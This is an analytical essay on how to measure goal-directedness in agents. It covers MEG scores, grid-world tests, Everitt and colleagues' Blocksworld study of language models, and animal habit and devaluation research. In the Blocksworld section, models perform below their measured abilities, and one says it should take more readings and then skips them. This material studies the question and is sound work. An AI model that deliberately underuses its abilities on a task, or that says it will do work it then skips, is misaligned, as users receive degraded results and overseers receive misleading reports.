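|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 92% |
| Top 1% | 100% | 9% |
| Top 10% | 20% | 1% |
| All plans | 2% | 0.1% |

From the first row to the second, the quantilizer becomes much less efficient but no less competent. Both versions choose plans because of where the plans lead, and would choose different ones if the tile moved. The goal is equally useful for predicting where each version will end up. This is a good reason to think that a less direct route doesn't always mean a weaker goal.

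But efficiency still matters. If the tile is in the top-right corner, only 70 plans succeed. The 0.1% quantilizer still always reaches it, but the 1% quantilizer now does so in only 11% of runs, because the wandering that looked harmless when the tile was close makes it fail when there is no time to spare. So efficiency in an easy layout can help us predict competence in a harder one, although we could measure that directly by testing the harder layout.

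### The mean or the worst environment

MEG measures how well a goal predicts a policy's behaviour in the situations the policy actually encounters. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if different first actions lead them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee outside the tested conditions the main drawback of their measure. For future work, they suggest calculating MEG after deliberately changing the environment, which might distinguish a true goal from one that usually coincides with it.

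To score a policy across several environments, we could calculate a score in each one and take the mean or the lowest. Alternatively, we could treat the difference between the environments as part of one larger problem and calculate a single score, with the same β throughout. MacDermott and colleagues do this in their mouse example, where the cheese is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

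The table compares these methods for four mice, using the version of MEG that is negative when a mouse does worse than random.

| Behaviour | Competence | Cheese on right | Cheese on left | Mean | Lowest | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
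| Right if the cheese is on the right, otherwise random | 75% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Always right | 50% | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

The sign is essential because, without it, a mouse that always goes right would score 0.69 on each side, giving it the same mean and lowest score as a mouse that always finds the cheese. The single model avoids this problem because no one value of β can predict that the mouse approaches the cheese on one side and avoids it on the other.

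The mean is higher for the mouse that is perfect on one side and random on the other (0.35) than for the mouse that is fairly good on both (0.19), even though the second mouse gets the cheese more often. MEG rises faster as behaviour approaches perfection, so excellent performance in one environment can make up for random behaviour in another. Using the lowest score reverses the order, because a policy must do well in every environment to score highly. This makes sense if a single failure would be serious, or if we want to know whether the policy responds to the goal wherever it is. But, as with Collman's version of focus, one confusing environment can cancel success in all the others.

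A tester can also take an intermediate approach and score each policy by the least favourable weights in a plausible range. This adapts a decision rule that Kosoy describes in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The rule is for agents that know too little to justify a single probability distribution, and it tells them to maximize the lowest expected value across a set of distributions. Suppose we only know that the cheese will be on the left between 30% and 70% of the time. The one-sided mouse then scores 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.21, slightly more than the consistent mouse's 0.19. If the cheese could be on the left up to 80% of the time, the one-sided mouse's score would fall to 0.14, below the consistent mouse's.

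Raw scores also depend on how difficult each environment is. Policy C finds the tile perfectly in both top corners of the grid, but its MEG is 6.84 in the harder layout and 3.92 in the easier one. The harder layout therefore counts for more than its stated weight in a mean of raw scores. Using the lowest raw score instead gives too much weight to easy environments, because a perfect agent scores lowest in the easiest one, where success is the weakest evidence of a goal. If the tester added a layout where almost any behaviour succeeded, C's lowest score would fall close to 0 even though it never missed the tile.

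Dividing each score by the score of an optimal policy in the same layout would correct this. C would then score 1 in both corners, while A and B would each score 1 in one corner and about 0 in the other. The ratio is unreliable in layouts so easy that even an optimal policy scores almost 0, so a tester should leave those out. Competence doesn't need rescaling, but a layout where every policy succeeds adds no information about it either.

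## Telling lack of ability from lack of a goal

Dividing a policy's score by an optimal policy's score corrects for the difficulty of the layout, but not for the policy's limited ability. AlphaGo loses to AlphaZero even though its goal is to win, so failure is not always evidence that a policy lacks a goal.

How much a failure counts against a goal depends on how likely an agent with that goal would have been to succeed. Suppose the goal is to reach a particular tile, and an agent without the goal would miss it 95% of the time. If an agent with the goal would miss it only 5% of the time, a miss is 19 times as likely without the goal as with it. But if the layout is so difficult that an agent with the goal would miss the tile 90% of the time, a miss is only about 1.06 times as likely without the goal, so it is almost no evidence against the goal.

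### Three agents in the wrong corner

An agent that fails after a perturbation may be unable to do the new task, may have a false belief about the new layout, or may not be aiming at that outcome at all. These can look identical from outside. On the 5 by 5 grid, suppose the agent starts in the bottom-right corner, four steps below the tile's usual place in the top-right corner. A tester moves the tile to the top-left corner and puts a wall in the cell immediately to the left of the old corner. An agent can still reach the tile in 8 steps if it turns left lower down. Three agents each go up four times instead, and then stay in the top-right corner:

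- The *short-sighted agent* is heading for the tile and can see both the tile and the wall. But it only takes steps that bring it nearer to the tile, and it goes up before it goes left. In the corner, the wall blocks the only such step, and the agent can't plan a route that begins by going back down.
- The *agent with an old map* is heading for the tile and can plan any route, but its map still shows the tile in the top-right corner.
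- The *corner seeker* has a correct map and can plan any route, but it is heading for the corner.

The tester can separate them by removing the wall, giving the agent a correct map, or both. The table shows where each agent finishes.

| Change | Short-sighted agent | Agent with an old map | Corner seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Remove the wall | Tile | Corner | Corner |
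| Correct the map | Corner | Tile | Corner |
| Both | Tile | Tile | Corner |

The last row matters because an agent may have more than one problem. If it is short-sighted and also has an old map, neither change will help on its own, and a tester who tries them one at a time will mistake it for a corner seeker. Even an agent that stays in the corner after both changes may have some other limitation the tester hasn't considered. Success at reaching something else is better evidence of a different goal. If the tester now puts a wall halfway up the right-hand column, the corner seeker will go round it to reach the corner. An agent with the tile as its goal and an up-to-date map would have no reason to do that.

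*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an algorithm that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together from its movements in a simple grid world. Its inferences resembled those of human judges, who also explained odd choices by false beliefs or strong temptations. But a few actions often fitted several sets of preferences, so a tester needs to make further changes to the environment to tell them apart.

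Arghal and colleagues looked for false beliefs inside a language model. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on 7 by 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The researchers used their probes to decode the model's map of the grid at each step, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

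This is suggestive, but a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by coincidence, because on open ground two of the four moves usually lead nearer to any given target. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded maps (about 87% against 82.5%), so the maps cannot be accurate records of what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the maps are inaccurate because they reduced a blurred position to a single cell. In the densest mazes, the decoded maps accounted for only 37.4% of the wrong moves. The model might have made many of the others because it had difficulty planning long detours.

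### Comparing an agent with its own ability

To judge how much a failure counts as evidence against a goal, we need a separate estimate of what the agent can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that a system can have a capability and still fail to show it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) warns that tests of what AI systems tend to do often fail to separate tendency from ability when some situations are harder than others.

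Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares the agent's return, which is the total reward it collects, with the return it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities:

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (M − E[R_π₀])

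E[R_π] is the average return of the agent's policy π, and E[R_π₀] is the average return of a random policy. M is the highest average return of any policy with the agent's level of relevant capability, c. The score is 0 for random performance and 1 for an agent that does as well as its capabilities allow.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are drawn uniformly between 5 and 10 cm. On average, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm, and the tallest two make one of 17 cm. The other returns in the table are invented.

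| Agent | Random choice | Predicted from ability | Actual | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at measuring | 15.0 cm | 16.9 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.63 |
| Poor at measuring | 15.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1 |

The first agent's score is (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.9 − 15.0) = 0.63. It builds taller towers than the second agent but scores lower because it could have done better. If we compared both agents with a perfect builder instead, the first would score 0.6 and the second 0.5, reversing their order.

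A negative score means the agent does worse than random. An agent that knew all the heights and always built the shortest tower would average 13 cm and score −1, which suggests it has the opposite goal.

### Building towers from blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in Blocksworld, a text environment with three, four or five blocks. The model can reason freely before each action, such as picking up a block or stacking it on another. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. After one reading of each, an 8 cm block will look taller than a 9 cm block about 20% of the time. Averaging four readings of each reduces this to about 5%.

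The models attempted four composite tasks, and the researchers measured the abilities each one requires in separate subtasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Thinking of divisions, evaluating them, selecting the best |
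| Plan and Execute | Choose a division in the same way and build it | The same three, and building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the environment's reply has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each prediction of what a model could achieve. For Information Gathering, they took the true heights of the blocks and added errors drawn from the model's own results in the height subtask. They picked the two blocks that looked tallest and recorded the true height of the resulting tower. For Cognitive Effort, they included only as many divisions as the model had thought of, and added the model's typical errors in evaluating and selecting them.

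The experiment, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind. It left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. All eight models are now well behind the leading ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models.

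Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, so close to 1 (full goal-directedness) that the researchers could not be sure they fell short. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, reads their scores as over 95% and GPT-4's as over 70%. It argues that with scores already so near the maximum, the measure can't show whether later models are more goal-directed.

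The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model measured each block significantly fewer times when this was part of a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a block's height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a single reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take more, and continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block is taller than 10 cm. If we take its statement at face value, the model did not mistakenly believe that one reading was enough.

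The Plan and Execute task shows how the score differs from success. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built towers as well in the full task as in the building subtask. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect in the subtask but no better than the others at the full task, so they scored lower.

### Encouragement and consistency

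Everitt and colleagues also tried encouraging and discouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse, particularly with five blocks. Even when encouraged, it performed well below the level its measured abilities predicted.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a prompt described the task as meaningless or futile, the models wrote less, and another language model rated their effort and performance lower. Promises of money, threats and other attempts to motivate the models had mixed effects. But the prompts about futility told the models that there was no point in trying hard, so a model that did less may have been following the prompt.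 That would be a change in its goal rather than in its willingness to pursue goals.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four composite tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They also compared this ranking with results from two other tests. In one, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed at a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The heights the models achieved matched the ranking except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight. The other test compared the median number of readings each model took in the height subtask, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash was out of order.

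This is reasonable evidence of consistency within Blocksworld, but the composite tasks share most of their subtasks, so an error in measuring one ability would affect several scores. The researchers themselves would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

### What the score takes for granted

The predictions can be wrong if the list of subtasks leaves out an ability the task requires. In Information Gathering, the simulation assumes that a model with good estimates will pick the right two blocks and stack them correctly, so the score counts a mistake in either step as a lack of goal-directedness. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together. Judging by the researchers' logs, the models nearly always did, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. *GDM paper* adds that the method works only for tasks that divide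 cleanly into subtasks whose results predict performance on the whole task.

Abilities may also combine less well than the simulation predicts. If an agent has a 5% chance of error at each of ten steps, it will complete all ten without an error about 60% of the time. The simulation accounts for this because it adds the errors from each stage. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, suggests that real agents do worse than this on long tasks, perhaps because they are poor at detecting and undoing early errors. It also reports that agents that get most steps right often fail the whole task. An agent that can't combine its skills would therefore get the same low score as one that doesn't try to use them.

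Everitt and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, that models do worse simply because the conversation is longer. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, so length was not the main problem. But the experimenters decided what to do next, so the result doesn't rule out that the models were unable to organize the work themselves.

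The hardest assumption to defend is that the models made a full effort in the subtasks. If the agent that is good at measuring took just as little care in the subtask, the prediction would fall from 16.9 to 16.2 cm and its score would rise from 0.63 to 1. Everitt and colleagues assume only that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks, which is plausible. But they also treat the number of readings in the height subtask as a sign of goal-directedness. If they are right, a less goal-directed model will seem less able than it is, and its score will be too high.

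Other studies give reasons to doubt that models make a full effort even in short tasks. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often left out required parts of an answer by default, although they could write much longer answers when strongly prompted. Many newer models have an adjustable effort setting, but the highest setting doesn't necessarily show the most a model can do. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher settings led agents to look up existing solutions and check their own work more, but neither reliably improved the results. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol failed at its highest setting and passed at a low one.

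No agent can do better than its true abilities allow, so a score above 1 means that the tester has misjudged the agent's capabilities. For example, the agent that is poor at measuring would score 1.5 if it built towers of 16.5 cm on average. It may have tried less hard in the subtask, or the longer task may have given it time to notice and correct its mistakes. With few runs, it may also have been lucky.

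Finally, the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block many times. A low score could therefore mean that a model is pursuing brevity as well as a tall tower. A tester could check this by requiring a long answer either way, so that skipping measurements wouldn't make it shorter.

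### Mistakes as a mark of goal-directedness

Some recent work in the philosophy of biology treats the possibility of error as a mark of goal-directedness. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues argue in *Biological Mistakes* that organisms get things wrong, while atoms and inorganic molecules only do what physical law requires. On this view, a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick has made a mistake, unlike a marble that settles in a dent halfway down a bowl.

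*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how such errors arise. An organism responds to a *marker*, a physical sign that usually accompanies the thing that matters to it, rather than directly to the thing itself. Blood platelets, for example, respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. They have no receptors for injury itself, so if they meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they may form a clot where there is no injury and block the artery.

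Hill and colleagues use this to answer an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, so Nagel's account seems to imply that the immune system's goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infectious agents, but it misdirects the attack because it can't distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those of an infection. Similarly, the agent with an old map goes to the wrong corner because it is looking for the tile.

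If they are right, a policy can have a goal without succeeding in every environment, and a low success rate may reflect misleading markers. But error can't replace success as the criterion, because we have to know the goal before we can call a failure a mistake. The agent with an old map makes the same journey as the corner seeker, but only the corner seeker reaches its goal. Hill and colleagues judge organisms by whether their actions serve goals such as nutrition and survival, but a trained policy has no obvious equivalent. We can't use its designer's intention instead, because then every case of goal misgeneralization would be merely a mistake.

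Behavior after an error can be more informative than the error. The worm *C. elegans* approaches some harmful bacteria because they smell like food, but it learns to avoid the smell after experience with them. If the smell had been its goal, it would have had no reason to stop approaching it. A tester can look for similar correction in a policy that is still learning. If training has ended, the tester can instead supply the missing information, as with the corrected map.

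Barandiaran and Rama also hold that any explanation in terms of goals must allow for error. Their main example is that infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place may still reach there after watching someone hide it in another. The infant may have lost track of the toy, like the agent with an old map, or may know where it is but be unable to hold back a practised movement.

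## Tests that separate habit from goal pursuit

An infant who knows where the toy is but still reaches for its old hiding place seems to be acting out of habit. Researchers who study animal learning use "habit" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it means anything a person does often. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) say that a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and that the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is behaviour that past rewards have reinforced. It is quick and takes little effort, but it continues even when the outcome loses its value or no longer depends on the action.

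An experimenter can test for a habit by making the outcome worthless (outcome devaluation) or by breaking the link between action and outcome (contingency degradation). Neither test changes the starting point, the obstacles or the layout.

### Making the outcome worthless

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, described two experiments on rats. The procedure has three stages:

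1. *Training.* Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They also receive another food, which doesn't depend on the lever.
2. *Devaluation.* With no lever present, some of the rats eat the pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several pairings they eat fewer pellets. In a comparison group, the illness does not follow the pellets.
3. *Test.* The rats can press the lever again, but it no longer produces any food.

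The rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the comparison group. No press had ever led to illness, so the rats could not have learned from experience that pressing was bad. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. A habit that only links the sight of the lever to pressing contains no information about pellets, so an aversion to them would not affect it.

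The test takes place without food because even a habit can change with new experience. According to *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, the habit system changes behaviour only after new experience of reward, whereas the goal-directed system adapts quickly. If the lever still produced pellets, a rat pressing out of habit would soon taste one and might stop pressing for that reason. Withholding food eventually makes all the rats press less, so the evidence is the difference between the groups, not the decline itself.

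*The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) shows that the result of a devaluation test can depend on whether the rats receive food during it. Rats with damage to a part of the cortex involved in taste still learned to press a lever or pull a chain for food. The damage weakened the effect of devaluation, but only when the test took place without food, so a test with food would not have revealed the problem.

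The animal must also have had a chance to learn the new value. Rats that learn to press a lever for food when hungry press less when full only if they have already eaten that food while full. Without that experience, a rat might keep pressing because it falsely believes the food is still as good as before, not because pressing is a habit.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats became less sensitive to devaluation with more training. Dolan and Dayan add that habits develop most readily when there is one action and one outcome, and when food becomes available only after an interval, so pressing faster earns little extra. They also describe evidence that goal-directed action and habit depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum form habits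 early.

An outcome can also gain value. In one experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salty solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned the salty solution pressed more than the others, even though the lever now produced nothing. They had learned that the solution was salty before they needed salt. But this result is ambiguous, because the increase may come from cues that make an animal more active in general when they predict something it needs.

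### Breaking the link between action and outcome

In contingency degradation, the food keeps its value, but the animal gets just as much of it without acting. Suppose that in any ten-second period a rat has a 20% chance of food if it presses the lever and no chance if it doesn't. The experimenter then delivers free food in 20% of the periods without a press. Pressing no longer affects the chance of food, so a goal-directed rat presses less.

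During degradation, food still follows a press as often as before, so a mechanism that strengthens whatever the animal did just before a reward would keep the rat pressing. This makes degradation a good test of whether the rat knows what its action causes. Its disadvantage compared with devaluation is that the rat usually has to experience the free food. A rat that merely keeps running averages of what it gets from pressing and from waiting will also learn, in time, that the two are equal, so the experimenter has to look at how quickly pressing declines. In rats, the two tests tend to agree. Damage to the prelimbic area of the frontal cortex abolishes sensitivity to both.

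### Blocked paths and opposite arms

Before these experiments, psychologists argued about habits mostly using maze studies. One side held that a rat learns a chain of responses, each triggered by what it sees or feels at that point, while Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a map of the maze. The best-known evidence for Tolman's view was latent learning, in which rats that have explored a maze without reward later learn to reach food there faster than rats new to the maze. No reward had strengthened any of their turns, so they must have learned something about the maze itself.

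A map should also help when a path is blocked. Dolan and Dayan illustrate this with Tolman and Honzik's maze, which has a short, a medium and a long path to the food. Suppose the paths are 4, 6 and 10 metres long, and the short and medium paths share their last metre. The rat takes the short path and, after 3 metres, finds a boulder where the shared stretch begins. If it has a map, it knows that the medium path is blocked too, so it goes back and takes the long one, walking 16 metres in all. If it has only learned how good each path usually is, it tries the medium path next, meets the same boulder after 5 metres, and walks 26 metres in all before it reaches the food.

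Both rats reach the food, so we can't tell them apart by whether they succeed unless there is a time limit. We also can't tell them apart if the boulder blocks only the short path, because both rats then take the medium path.

The plus-maze tests a different distinction, between going to a place and repeating a turn. Its four arms meet in the middle. A rat that always starts in the south arm and finds food in the west arm has to turn left each time, so "go to the west arm" and "turn left" describe the same behaviour. The experimenter then starts the rat from the north arm. A rat going to the place turns right and reaches the west arm, while a rat repeating the turn goes left and ends up in the east arm.

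In Packard and McGaugh's experiments, rats early in training went to the place where they had found food, and this choice depended on the hippocampus. With more practice, they instead repeated the turn they had learned, which depended on the striatum. Temporarily disabling either region had different effects early and late in training.

Going to the west arm can itself be a habit, so the rats that went to the place did not necessarily have a goal. If the food there now makes a rat ill and the rat still runs to the west arm from every starting point, it passes the plus-maze test but fails the devaluation test. Dolan and Dayan point out that movement through space may rely on special mechanisms for geometry, or on an automatic tendency to approach things that predict food, whether or not approaching them helps. This is partly why later researchers preferred levers.

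### Stored values and planning

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that have followed it. A *model-based* learner, or planner, stores what each action leads to and works out the values when it has to choose. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* explains that a planner combines its predictions with separately learned information about each outcome's current value.

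Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, with cheese worth 10 behind the left door and grain worth 6 behind the right. A model-free learner has tried both doors many times and has stored the values 10 and 6. A planner has stored "left leads to cheese" and "right leads to grain". Both go left. Both then eat cheese somewhere else and become ill, so cheese is now worth 0.

At the next choice, the planner compares 0 for the left door with 6 for the right door and goes right. The model-free learner has not been through the left door since the cheese lost its value, so it still values that door at 10 and goes left.

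If the cheese is still there, the model-free learner will also switch before long. Suppose after each choice it moves the chosen door's stored value a fifth of the way towards the reward it just received. The left door's value falls from 10 to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, which is below the right door's 6, so the learner tries the right door on its fourth choice. A tester who recorded only settled behaviour would find no difference between the agents.

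Removing the food doesn't stop the model-free learner's stored value from falling, because finding nothing counts as 0, just as finding the devalued cheese does. But without food, the value would fall at the same rate if the cheese were still good. The model-free learner therefore behaves the same whether or not the cheese has lost its value, while the planner's first choice differs. So the experiment needs both a test without food and a comparison group for which the cheese is still good.

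Psychologists often treat habits as model-free learning, but some now doubt this. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* points out that a model-free learner can adjust to devaluation, but more slowly, especially when it must change the stored values of many situations. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts hold that repetition strengthens a habit, whatever the reward. An agent with this kind of habit would keep choosing the left door after three bad meals, because each visit would strengthen its tendency to go left. A tester can distinguish the two accounts by leaving the spoiled cheese in place after the test without food and seeing whether the agent ever switches doors.

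People seem to use both model-free learning and planning. In a task devised by Daw and colleagues, each of two options usually leads to its own second choice, but occasionally to the other option's. Suppose someone picks option 1, arrives by a rare chance at the second choice that normally follows option 2, and wins a reward there. A model-free learner picks option 1 again because a reward followed it, but a planner picks option 2 because it leads to that second choice more often. According to Dolan and Dayan, a mixture of the two methods fitted people's choices best, and the proportions varied widely between people. Model-free choices became much more common when people had to do another demanding task at the same time.

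### New layouts and new values

A policy that survives a change of layout need not respond to devaluation, and a policy that responds to devaluation need not survive a change of layout. The two doors are enough to show this. Consider four agents:

- The *left-turner* always goes left.
- The *scent follower* goes through whichever door smells of cheese.
- The *planner with a fixed map* remembers that cheese is on the left and grain on the right, and goes to whichever food is currently worth more.
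- The *planner with a fresh map* does the same, but smells both doors first and corrects its map.

The tester can swap the contents of the two rooms, make the cheese worthless, or do both. The table shows which food each agent finds on its first choice after the change.

| | No change | Rooms swapped | Cheese worthless | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better food | Cheese | Cheese | Grain | Grain |
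| Left-turner | Cheese | Grain | Cheese | Grain |
| Scent follower | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
| Planner with a fixed map | Cheese | Grain | Grain | Cheese |
| Planner with a fresh map | Cheese | Cheese | Grain | Grain |

If all four conditions have equal weight, the left-turner, the scent follower and the planner with a fixed map each find the better food half the time, but they fail for different reasons. The planner with a fixed map pursues the better food but goes to the wrong place when the food has moved. The scent follower can find cheese anywhere, but would do so even if cheese made it ill. The left-turner responds to neither change and finds the better food in the last column only because the two changes cancel out, so a tester who made both changes at once would have confused it with the best of the four.

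Adding more layouts makes the scent follower look better without making it any more sensitive to value. With ten doors and cheese behind each in turn, the scent follower succeeds in all ten layouts using only one stored rule, while the planner with a fixed map succeeds in one.

The scent follower can fairly be described as having the goal of reaching cheese, since its competence in the table would be 100% if the tester had named cheese as the outcome. Devaluation tests a narrower claim, that the agent goes to the cheese because of what the cheese is worth to it. The planner that always found the tile on the 5 by 5 grid would also fail this test, since it would keep going to the tile whatever the tile was worth. Animal learning researchers would call this a habit, even though the planner plans a new route in every layout. It seems better to report the competence and devaluation results separately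 than to argue over which one decides whether the agent has a goal.

An agent that fails a devaluation test may keep going left because its habit is too strong, or because it never learned that the left door leads to cheese. The tester can check which is true by asking the agent, or by showing it which food it will need and then immediately letting it choose between the doors.

Approach behaviour in animals is not always as rigid as the scent follower's. Some rats, known as sign-trackers, approach a cue that predicts food instead of the place where the food arrives. Derman and colleagues reported that this behaviour is sensitive to devaluation, although the paper on sign-tracking notes that they had no rats that approached the food location for comparison. So we can't assume that an animal heading for a cue is indifferent to what the cue predicts.

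### The wasp that repeats its check

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often illustrate mindless behaviour with *Sphex*, a digger wasp. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the usual version of the story, she did this forty times. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces this version to a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous.

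The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported forty repetitions by a single wasp in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with a related wasp on three days. It changed its behaviour after four repetitions on each of the first two days and after seven on the third. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although Keijzer found it in the same paragraph as the forty repetitions in the book that was probably Wooldridge's source.

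Later studies also gave mixed results.

| Study | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before the wasp drags the prey in |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Brockmann (1985) | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

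Of the 22 wasps in Brockmann's study that either repeated the check every time or broke out of the repetition, 12 (55%) kept repeating it, which suggests that endless repetition is common but far from universal. There may also be good reasons for going back in. Teschner noticed that some wasps go inside to turn round, so the visit is part of dragging in the prey as well as a check. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and re-entering helped keep the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel.

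Moving the cricket shows that one part of the wasp's routine depends on where the cricket is and not on whether she has just checked the burrow. This is not a devaluation or degradation test, because she still needs the food for her young and bringing the cricket back is still a necessary step. By Lee and McShea's definition she is even persistent, because she returns to her course after each disturbance.

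Another of Baerends's experiments comes closer to changing the value of an outcome. *A. adriaansei* brings several caterpillars to each nest over a few days, and inspects the nest before it brings more. Baerends used a plaster nest so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps brought more or fewer depending on what they had found at the inspection, and the effect lasted into the next day. The species can therefore vary its deliveries with the needs of its young, even though it might repeat a check twenty times, and judging the animal as a whole would hide this difference.

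### Trying to produce habits in people

Early experiments on people gave results much like those from rats. Dolan and Dayan describe a study by Valentin and colleagues in which people learned two actions that earned different foods, then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. In a test without food, they chose the action for that food less often. Tricomi and colleagues gave one group a little training and another group a lot. After devaluation, only the group with little training responded less, as expected if practice turns goal-directed actions into habits.

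This result has proved hard to reproduce. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five attempts to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what they needed to learn the task. All five failed, according to Schulz and Scheuber (2026) in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*

A person may have a strong habit and still override it when an experimenter has just announced that a food is worthless. Devaluation tests measure which kind of control governs behavior during the test, so a normal response doesn't rule out a habit. A second demanding task makes people rely more on stored values, so testing them while they are distracted might reveal habits that an ordinary test misses. People also make *slips of action*, in which a familiar cue triggers a trained response that no longer serves their purpose. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which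 a diet that lowers dopamine made these slips more frequent but did not affect how well people learned the task.

The failures matter for theories of obsessive-compulsive disorder. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients were as good as healthy people at learning which responses earned rewards, but they knew less about which outcome each response earned and responded more often for outcomes that had become worthless. Their habits may be too strong, or their goal-directed control may be too weak. De Wit and colleagues think their five failures to produce habits in healthy people through long training support the second explanation, because they make an excess of habit a less likely cause of compulsions. That inference is weaker if the healthy volunteers formed habits but suppressed them.

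### Devaluation tests for artificial agents

A devaluation test has to be adapted for a trained policy, because the policy doesn't usually receive its reward as an input. If a tester sets the reward for cheese to 0 after training, the policy's observations don't change, so it can't respond. The tester has to convey the change to the policy, either through further experience or in words.

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that does this with a language model agent. They would train two identical copies of the agent, one briefly and one at length, rewarding the right response to each cue. They would then either set one outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent would get no feedback during the test. The two explanations of compulsive behaviour make different predictions about an agent that keeps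 responding.

| Explanation | Brief and long training | Knowledge of which response earns what | Switching off the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Insensitive after both | Poor | Still insensitive |
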